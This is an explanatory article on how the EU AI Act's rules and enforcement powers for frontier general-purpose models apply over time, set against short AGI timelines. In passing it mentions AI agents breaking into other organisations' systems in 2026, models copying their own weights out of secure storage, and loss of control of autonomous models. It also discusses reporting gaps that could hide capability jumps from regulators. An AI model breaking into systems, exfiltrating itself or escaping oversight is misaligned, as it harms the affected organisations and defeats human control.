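# EU enforcement of frontier AI rules and the late-2020s AGI forecasts: how the dates compare

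## What are the AI Office, general-purpose AI models and short AGI timelines?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and later amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). One chapter places duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can question those companies, examine their models and fine them. These duties and powers start in stages between August 2025 and August 2027.

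Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of AI research in the next few years. They think progress could then speed up sharply inside a handful of companies, perhaps before outsiders notice. Which parts of the EU's reporting regime will be working before any such speed-up, and would they show the Commission that it was happening?

### General-purpose models and the systemic-risk class

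Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers sorted these by risk, banning a few uses, putting strict conditions on "high-risk" ones, and leaving the rest with lighter duties or none. A separate chapter covers models, the trained networks that companies build these systems around. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on models such as GPT-5.

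*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, which means first making them available in the EU in the course of business. It is hard to say how far that exception reaches, since a company may work with its best model for months before selling access to it.

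A model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that depend on a model. The European Commission gives two examples in its questions and answers on the Act: a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and problems in keeping control of an autonomous model. Recital 110, part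 of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. This mention seems to be the closest the Act's text comes to what the forecasters describe, since the Act has no category called AGI and no threshold for automated research.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. When considering a designation, it must look at factors such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the training data and the amount of computation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list in *Annex 13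 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*.

High-impact capabilities are, by definition, capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the ...". The bar is therefore relative, and it rises whenever somebody releases a better model. That is awkward to apply to a model nobody has tested yet, and the Act supplies a number as well. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models gives a feel for the size:

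training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25, operations, which is just over the 10^25 threshold.

Such a number is useful for early warning because a company plans how much computation it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. But computation is a rough measure of ability. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a very capable model could one day fall below the threshold while an inefficient one exceeds it.

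The lawmakers allowed for both errors. A provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and Article 51 obliges it to adjust the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. The July 2026 text keeps the figure at 10^25.

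### Why the Commission supervises these models

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The Office's staff carry out the supervision, while the Commission formally makes decisions and imposes fines.

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. For general-purpose models, *Article 88*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission exclusive powers of supervision and enforcement and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. According to *Recital 162* in the European Commission's edition, this arrangement makes the best use of centralised expertise at EU level. That reason is plausible, since few companies train these models, few people know how to examine them, and 27 national teams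 would have had to compete for the same specialists.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the General Data Protection Regulation. National authorities enforce that regulation, and critics say some of them have too few resources and apply uneven standards. Member states have also been slow to set up national enforcement of the AI Act. They had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin counted eight contact points out of 27 on the Commission's list. If lawmakers had left frontier models to the same national bodies, a developer might have had no working supervisor in much of the EU at that date.

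The weakness of this arrangement is that enforcement depends on the capacity of one office. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July 2026 amendment added to the AI Office's work, which now also includes supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq set out in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In a recital to the amending regulation, lawmakers asked the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, but a recital explains a law and is not binding by itself.

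### The Code of Practice

The Act obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without explaining in any detail how a company should go about it. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts prepared it in a process open to companies and other interested groups, and it came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page presents it as a voluntary tool in three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out how a provider can build the copyright policy that the Act demands; providers of any general-purpose model can use them. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are in the systemic-risk class. Its signatories commit, among other things, to send the AI Office a Model Report, which explains how they assessed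 and reduced a model's systemic risks. (The EU has another code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories. It has no bearing on any of this.)

In early September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and some smaller firms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. At the time, it called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

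Meta refused to sign any of the code of practice, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it said went beyond the Act, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The September list of signatories still did not include Meta, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The safety chapter is the most relevant to sudden jumps in capability, so Meta's absence leaves a real gap, while xAI's partial signature, which covers that chapter, matters little here.

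Signing the Code mostly changes how a company proves that it obeys the law. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate, so a signatory can show compliance by following it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories do so. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way, such as a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing. A company that signs only some chapters loses these advantages for the chapters it does not sign. The Commission may also count adherence in a company's favour when setting a fine, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025).

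The legal duties are the same whether or not a company signs the code of practice. They bind both Meta and OpenAI, and the Commission can investigate either company. Signing also gives a company no "presumption of conformity". Under EU product law, a manufacturer who follows official technical standards gets this presumption, which means it counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. Lawmakers wrote in the amending regulation that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption, so they removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act.

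The commitment is also fairly easy to undo. According to the European Commission, a signatory can withdraw at any time, and when the Code changes, each company decides afresh whether to sign the new version. The Commission must review the Code at least every two years. A regime that relies on the Code for its detail therefore depends, to some extent, on companies continuing to find it convenient. So far, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission explainer.

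### AGI, automated research and short timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans do, at least as well as they do it. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while other definitions require more or don't mention economic value. Two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different things.

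The automation of AI research is a narrower idea than AGI. It means that AI systems do the work of an AI company's engineers and scientists, which includes writing code, designing and running experiments, and eventually choosing which ideas to pursue. A system could do this without being able to work as a nurse or a trial lawyer, so automated AI research may well come before AGI in the broad sense. It gets special attention because it could create a feedback loop. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. People disagree about how strong this loop would be. Experiments also need scarce computer chips, so hardware would still limit a company with unlimited automated researchers.

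A "timeline" is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A short timeline puts it within a few years, though there is no official cut-off. Some people with short timelines have written them out as scenarios, which are dated accounts of who builds what and when others find out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind it.

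In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses each new model to speed up development of the next. It holds back its strongest models for a time, and only its own staff, a small circle of US officials and some Chinese spies know what they can do. The public and America's allies learn of the problem from a leak to a newspaper. The allies discover that the models they had seen were obsolete, and European leaders demand a pause. The scenario is fiction, and evidence only of what its authors worry about, but the worry is precise enough to test a law against. A company's internal models could be far more capable than anything it sells, and a government that monitors only products would have outdated information about what the company can do.

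This is why people with short timelines tend to want developers to report early. In a 2024 article for *TIME*, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed, among other measures, that developers disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them in a model still in development. The main reason is that officials need months to understand a new capability, find experts and agree on a response. If research is speeding up, a report published when the product is released, or a year later, may describe a model that its maker has already replaced. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so outsiders cannot rely on voluntary disclosure.

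One decent objection is that each additional person who knows about a secret model could leak it to a competitor or a hostile state. Another is that information is of little use to an office without the people to interpret it. Those who expect slow progress may also object that the paperwork is a certain burden imposed to address a speculative danger.

The objection from slow progress seems the weakest of these, because early reports are useful even if progress is slow. A regulator who sees every quarter that companies' internal models are only a little better than their public ones has good reason to relax. The security objection is harder to answer, but it mainly concerns how much detail a report contains and who may read it. A regulator could learn that a model now does most of a company's research without holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

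## Which duties and powers apply from which date?

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them, so it could not rely on getting early reports.

Article 113 of the Act sets the main schedule, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives its wording as amended in July 2026. Article 111 sets exceptions for products and models that companies were already selling when the rules took effect. One exception covers "earlier models", meaning general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

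The Act applies from 2 August 2026, except for the parts that Article 113 lists as starting earlier or later. Chapter V, which contains the duties for general-purpose models, started to apply on 2 August 2025. So did the chapters on governance and penalties, except Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine model developers. The articles on requests for information, model evaluations and corrective measures are in a chapter that Article 113 does not list, so they apply from 2 August 2026.

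| Date | What becomes owed | What becomes enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Nothing yet; the Act enters into force | Nothing |
| 2 February 2025 | Respect for the bans on certain uses of AI, and measures to teach staff about AI | Nothing yet; the chapter on penalties follows in August 2025 |
| 2 August 2025 | The model duties, for models that reach the EU market from this day on | The bans of February 2025, through penalties; for models, only the Commission's decisions on which ones are in the systemic-risk class |
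| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | The model duties, through requests for information, model evaluations, corrective measures and fines |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | The new bans |
| 2 August 2027 | The model duties, for earlier models | The same Commission powers, now over breaches involving earlier models |
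| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | Those rules, through national authorities and in some cases the AI Office |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Those rules, mainly through national authorities |

The fines for model developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

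Lawmakers started the model duties a year before most of the Act because the technology was moving quickly, according to a recital cited in *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). They left enforcement of those duties on the slower schedule, which is a little odd.

### The year without enforcement

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, give the fullest account of what the Commission expected in that year. The Commission acknowledged that it could not enforce the duties before 2 August 2026, but said they would apply regardless. A developer that ignored them was breaking the law but did not yet face a penalty.

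The Commission had one formal power in this period. From August 2025, it could decide which models belonged in the systemic-risk class, including by rejecting a company's argument that its model should stay out. This power determined which companies owed the heavier duties, but did not help the Commission find out whether they were complying.

The most concrete duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. For models that companies had already trained or were planning when the duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission counted the two weeks from that date, so companies had until 16 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If GPT-5 was over the threshold and counted as a new model, OpenAI could have notified the Commission nine days after the launch and still been on time.

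The Commission invited companies that expected difficulty complying to tell the AI Office how and when they would do so. It promised particular consideration to companies putting a systemic-risk model on the EU market for the first time. It also planned to allow for the immaturity of outside model testing, where methods still varied between evaluators.

During the year, the AI Office received information and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with a developer how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Office regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice". Now that it has formal powers, it intends to continue them and perhaps intensify them, and it may use those powers where dialogue is not enough. The Commission says the Office also set up the structures and expertise it needed for enforcement.

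It is hard to tell how much the year achieved, because the Commission's account includes no count of notifications or dialogues, no company names, and no example of a practice that changed. The new office probably did learn a good deal from talking to the companies it would later have to investigate. But it relied on what they chose to disclose, and it presumably heard least from the companies with the most to hide.

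The Commission also had to write its own procedures. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported in December that officials were drafting a single act on investigations, model evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the act entered into force on 10 August 2026. So for eight days the Commission could fine developers but had no procedural rules in force for doing so. The gap matters little, but it suggests that a year was only just enough time to prepare.

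### Can the Commission fine anyone for that year?

This is a practical question, because the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems began before 2 August.

There is a reasonable case that the Commission can fine developers for infringements committed after the Act's relevant provisions began to bind them in August 2025 but before fines became available in August 2026. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" infringed those provisions, and contains no express exception for the first year. A fine would also not come as a surprise, since both the power to fine and its start date were public in 2024.

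The case against fining companies for breaches before 2 August 2026 seems stronger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of the offence, and the Court of Justice has applied the ban on retroactive penalties to competition-law fines, which resemble those in Article 101. No fine applied before that date, because lawmakers had expressly delayed Article 101. A company could argue that it had read the law correctly and relied on it.

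In its guidelines, the European Commission wrote that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against developers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This fits the more cautious reading, because it describes companies still in breach when the powers began and leaves out those that had already corrected earlier breaches.

The Commission's ability to fine a company therefore depends largely on whether the breach ended before 2 August 2026. Suppose a company put a model on the market in October 2025 without the required summary of its training content. If the summary was still missing on 2 August 2026, the company was still in breach on that day and afterwards, and the Commission can fine it. If the company published the summary in June 2026, eight months late, a court is unlikely to uphold a fine.

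The same reasoning applies to incidents. A developer that learned of a serious incident in July 2026 and had not reported it by August was still breaching the duty to report, while one that reported late but before 2 August has probably escaped enforcement. Weak security remains a breach until it is fixed, even if the break-in that exposed it ended in July. Most duties for systemic-risk models are continuous, so few serious failures are likely to have ended before the deadline.

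It is unclear how far the months between August 2025 and August 2026 count towards the size of a fine. The Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasted. A company in breach since August 2025 would argue that its infringement counts only from August 2026. The Commission could reply that it is punishing only the later period but may still take into account how long the company had known about the problem. The Court of Justice has not yet had a case that required it to decide.

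Limitation periods do not answer the question. They determine how long the Commission may wait before acting on an infringement, and cannot create a fine for conduct that was never finable. The implementing regulation of August 2026 contains the periods for model cases. (The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act contains a five-year period as well, but that one is for cases about AI systems.)

The Commission can now send a formal request about events in 2025 or early 2026, even where it cannot impose a fine for those events. A false answer would be a new infringement with its own fine. This may be the most useful power in practice, because a regulator trying to understand how quickly a company's models improved needs information about past development more than it needs to collect fines.

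### What the July 2026 amendment moved

The European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. Its best-known effect was to postpone the high-risk rules. For systems in listed uses such as recruitment, they were delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For systems inside regulated products, they were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

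Lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of these rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final text instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan around, although lawmakers have now shown that they are willing to change such a date with a week's notice.

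The amendment, reported in the summer as a delay to the AI Act, postponed the rules for recruitment software but did not change the dates for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It rewrote the second paragraph of Article 111 and added a fourth, but kept the third, which gives providers of earlier models until August 2027 to comply. In Article 113 it changed the dates around point (b) but not point (b) itself, which covers the model duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also concluded that the postponement does not affect the enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026.

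The AI Office now has more work, and new powers for part of it. These powers cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The office can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms during an inspection. It can order the company to keep documents, and to give access to a system and explain it. It can also make the company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses to cooperate.

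None of this applies directly to supervising models. The Commission's list of its powers over models includes information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, but no inspection of premises. The AI Office could therefore inspect a developer's Dublin office if it suspected that a chatbot was not identified as one, but not if it suspected only an undeclared jump in the underlying model's ability. The right of entry also applies only within the EU, while the largest American developers do most of their research in the United States.

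Lawmakers restricted the use of material from such inspections to the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the model duties. A document that inspectors find while investigating a chatbot could therefore presumably support a case about the model. Companies will contest this if it ever happens.

The amendment also added a binding requirement, in Article 64, that the AI Office have adequate resources. This applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding still depends on the annual budget. The European Commission had estimated in its proposal that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. The 53 posts are for supervising AI systems and running a test environment for them, so they would add little to the supervision of models.

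The Commission may change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Once the Commission adopts an act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The act can take effect sooner if both say they have no objection. So even if the Commission responded immediately to a sudden jump in capabilities, a new threshold might take several months, although the Commission can designate an individual model without changing the threshold.

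### Which models have until August 2027?

Article 111 gives developers of earlier models until 2 August 2027 to take "the necessary steps" to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* describes the extension as time for suppliers to adapt their models. The extra time is reasonable for a developer that trained a model in 2023 and did not keep the records that the 2024 law requires.

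The relevant date is when a company first offered the model in the EU, not when training ended or the model launched elsewhere. A model that went on sale in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU in September would not qualify. For the models below, the public launch date is a fair guide to the EU date.

| Model | First public release | Deadline, going by release date alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 2 August 2027 |
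| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025, as a preview | 2 August 2027 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | None; duties apply from release |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | None; duties apply from release |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | None; duties apply from release |

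A developer whose model predates the cutoff gains less than the two extra years might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models, for which they need a copyright policy and a way of assessing systemic risk anyway, and the Commission allows a company to use one policy for all its models. The extension mostly saves them work specific to each old model, such as its documentation, training summary and risk assessment. Even in 2027, the Commission does not require developers to retrain an earlier model to undo what they did in the past. They may also leave gaps in the information about its training data where the facts are lost or would be disproportionately hard to recover, provided that they disclose and justify the gaps.

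The extension also covers the duty to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, so the AI Office may have no formal notification for some earlier models until August 2027. It can arguably still test them, because the Act allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks as well as to check compliance, and Article 111 postpones developers' duties but not the Commission's powers. But the Commission would struggle to fine a developer for not meeting a duty before that deadline.

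### Does a new version of an old model get the extra time?

The table lists each name as a separate model. The Commission does not assume this, and its definition could put some of the later releases on the other side of the cutoff.

Companies build a modern model in stages. Pre-training is usually the most expensive stage and also the longest, and in it the network learns general abilities from a huge amount of text and other data. The company then trains the network further to follow instructions, write code or reason at greater length. It can repeat this further training many times on the same pre-trained network and sell each result under a new name.

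Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Any further development by the same company or on its behalf, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The law firm Freshfields describes the definition the same way in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The Commission then stated that the extension to August 2027 covers earlier models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

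Together, the two statements can postpone the duties for a new release. Suppose a company finished a large pre-training run in 2024 and released a model from it in May 2025. It then trained the same network further and released a much better model in March 2026. Under the guidelines, the March release is still the May model. The company placed that model on the market before 2 August 2025, so the duties for both versions are not due until August 2027.

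Claude Opus 4.1 is the obvious candidate to count as an earlier model. It came out three days after the cut-off, and Anthropic presented it as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two share a pre-training run. If they do, Anthropic has until 2027 to bring Claude Opus 4.1 into compliance. GPT-5 is harder to place. Its name, which suggests a new model, has no legal significance. If OpenAI built it on a network it was already selling in another form, GPT-5 would be an earlier model too. Developers rarely publish which run a release comes from, so outsiders mostly cannot check. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out the date for each model and document their reasons, which is sensible because the AI Office may well ask for them.

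The wording of the Act gives some support to a company that relies on this. Old high-risk AI systems lose their exemption if their design changes significantly, but the paragraph on models, in the same article, has no such limit. A lawyer would argue that lawmakers could have included one for models and chose not to.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A judge might consider the extension's purpose. If it exists because developers cannot easily reconstruct what they did before the law applied, that is a good reason to excuse gaps in a summary of old training, but it does little to excuse a missing risk assessment for abilities the company added in 2026. The Commission would also be embarrassed if its own definition exempted a leading model. However, it said it would base its enforcement on the guidelines, and a company that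 followed them in good faith would have a strong defence against a fine for negligence.

The Commission had good reasons to define a model broadly. It wanted developers to assess risks continuously from the start of pre-training, instead of starting again with each new version. For a model fully subject to the Act, the broad definition extends the duties. It causes a problem only in combination with the transitional rule, and the Commission could solve most of that problem by stating that a later release with substantially greater capabilities does not get the rule's extra time.

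### How much will earlier models matter by then?

Models released before August 2025 will, in their original form, be hardly any guide to the frontier by August 2027, when their paperwork falls due. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index, and the lead on that index has changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about fifteen times in the 104 weeks between August 2025 and August 2027. Some of the changes are small, and the rate could slow down, but it would have to slow enormously for a model from early 2025 to be among the best in August 2027.

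Some of them will matter for other reasons. Companies keep old models in products that work well enough, and those models can still cause harm after better ones exist. Models with openly published weights last the longest, since anyone with a copy can keep using and modifying it after the developer loses interest. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is one of these. Completing its documentation in 2027 would somewhat help businesses that build on it, but no new safeguard from DeepSeek would reach the copies already downloaded.

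The earlier models to watch for a jump in capability are those whose pre-training runs still underlie newer releases. There may be several of these in 2026, and the number should fall as companies move to larger runs on newer chips. By August 2027 any such run will be more than two years old, and a leading developer is unlikely to still rely on one for its best model. The gap is therefore probably widest now, in the first year of the Commission's powers, and will probably have mostly closed before the legal deadline.

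## What must developers report, and how soon?

A developer should notify the Commission of a new frontier model before it finishes training the model, but its first detailed account of what the model can do is not due until release day. Between notification and release, the developer must give the AI Office a document on how it manages risk across its models. After release, it must provide updates and report any serious harm the model contributed to.

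The AI Act sets a specific time limit only for the first notice, which is due within two weeks. The other time limits come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and only companies that signed the chapter have committed to them.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Where the time limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a systemic-risk model | Training passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | The Act |
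| Safety framework | The notice and the planned release | Confirmed within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days of confirmation | The Code |
| Model Report | Release in the EU | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The Code |
| Updated Model Report | Six months passing, or a material change | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions; before release if the company is selling a changed version | The Code |
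| First incident report | The developer learns that its model was involved in serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The Code; the Act requires "without undue delay" |
| Later incident reports | The incident continues, or ends | Every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | The Code |

### The notice

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The second condition makes the notice early, because the Commission expects a company to estimate the total training compute before it begins a large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the company has to track the compute it actually uses, because later training adds to the total.

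Under the guidelines, a company's notice gives the estimated amount of computation, to two significant figures, and describes how the company worked it out. The estimate may be off by 30%. The Commission learns from this that a large model is coming and roughly how large, but not what anyone expects it to do. Only a company that wants its model kept out of the systemic-risk class has to supply more, including expected capabilities and forecast test results.

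Some improvements would not trigger a notice. The Commission treats all further training of the same network as part of one model, so a company that makes a big advance by training an existing network further has nothing new to notify. A company that uses a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation, also need not count the large model's training towards the smaller one's total computation. The smaller model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission could designate it, but would have to find out about it some other way.

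Notices will also become less informative as more models pass the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in July 2025, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that estimates pointed to hundreds of such models within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for some 5 to 15 companies. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. Without someone in that role, the Office could miss the significance of a notice about an unusually large training run.

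### The safety framework

A framework is a company's standing plan for assessing and limiting systemic risks. In it, the company defines risk tiers and describes the protections it would need at each. The company also says when during development it will run quick tests, such as after a given amount of training.

For each risk with defined tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. This is the most interesting requirement for early warning. The AI Office should therefore have a private estimate of when each signatory in the systemic-risk class will cross its next dangerous threshold, which is better information than most outside forecasters have.

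The usefulness of these estimates depends on how companies define the tiers, which they do themselves. If the tiers are broad, a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next one. The estimates can also become outdated. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. But the company only has to send the AI Office an updated framework, not the assessment behind it, and the five business days for sending it start when the company's own management approves the update.

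### The Model Report

The main document is the Model Report, in which the company justifies its decision that the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The company also gives its test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describes its safety and security measures. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators who tested the model. The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public receives at most a summary.

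The Code names the ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk, which is more explicit than anything in the Act. Several of its reporting requirements bear directly on automated research. The company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how later versions may differ. It must also report developments that change the risks more broadly, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

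A company whose model did most of its research would find it hard to fill in these items honestly without revealing that. But companies only have to give descriptions, often "high-level" ones, not measurements such as the share of research work that AI does. If one company wrote that its model "assists researchers" and another that its model "leads projects", the AI Office would struggle to tell which was further along in automating research.

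The Code lets a company delay its full report by up to 15 business days, or three weeks, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk picture. The interim report can leave out the test results and the account of how the company uses the model in its own research. Customers may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives the evidence for the company's conclusion. Even with a complete report, the company doesn't have to wait for approval and can release the model the day it sends the report.

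### Updates after release

Signatories must update the report at least every six months for models that are among their most capable on the market. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it counts as similarly safe to a model they have already assessed, or if they will release a more capable one in less than a month.

Developers must also update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think their safety justification no longer holds. The grounds include further training, new tools, more computation while the model is answering, and serious incidents or near misses. If a developer is about to sell a changed version, it must finish the update first. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean a week or a few months. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

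### Serious incidents

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines in the regime. The first report is due within two days if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights, and within ten days for a death. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches presumably have a shorter deadline than deaths because an attack may still be spreading.

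The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models badly will therefore find out later and report later. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can explain the underlying cause in the four-weekly reports or the final one.

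Suppose a developer learns on 10 September that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due by 15 September. If the incident is still unresolved, a second report is due by 13 October.

All of these deadlines depend on harm. A near miss does not require its own incident report, although it may require an updated Model Report. A sudden, large improvement in a model's ability to do AI research would not trigger a report through the fastest channel, because the improvement itself injures no one and breaches no system.

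### What companies outside the Code must do

Meta has not signed the Code, but it has the same two-week deadline for the Article 52 notice as other developers. If it has a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission interprets this duty, for all developers, as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

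Meta has no set timetable for reporting. It has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken, and the Office expects developers of such models to report proactively whether or not they have signed the Code. But Meta does not have to submit a document called a Model Report or update one every six months. It could propose a yearly report, and the Commission would then have to decide whether that was adequate. The Commission would probably judge incident reports against the Code's deadlines. A report on a cyberattack that arrived after six weeks would look like undue delay, since competitors have promised theirs within five days.

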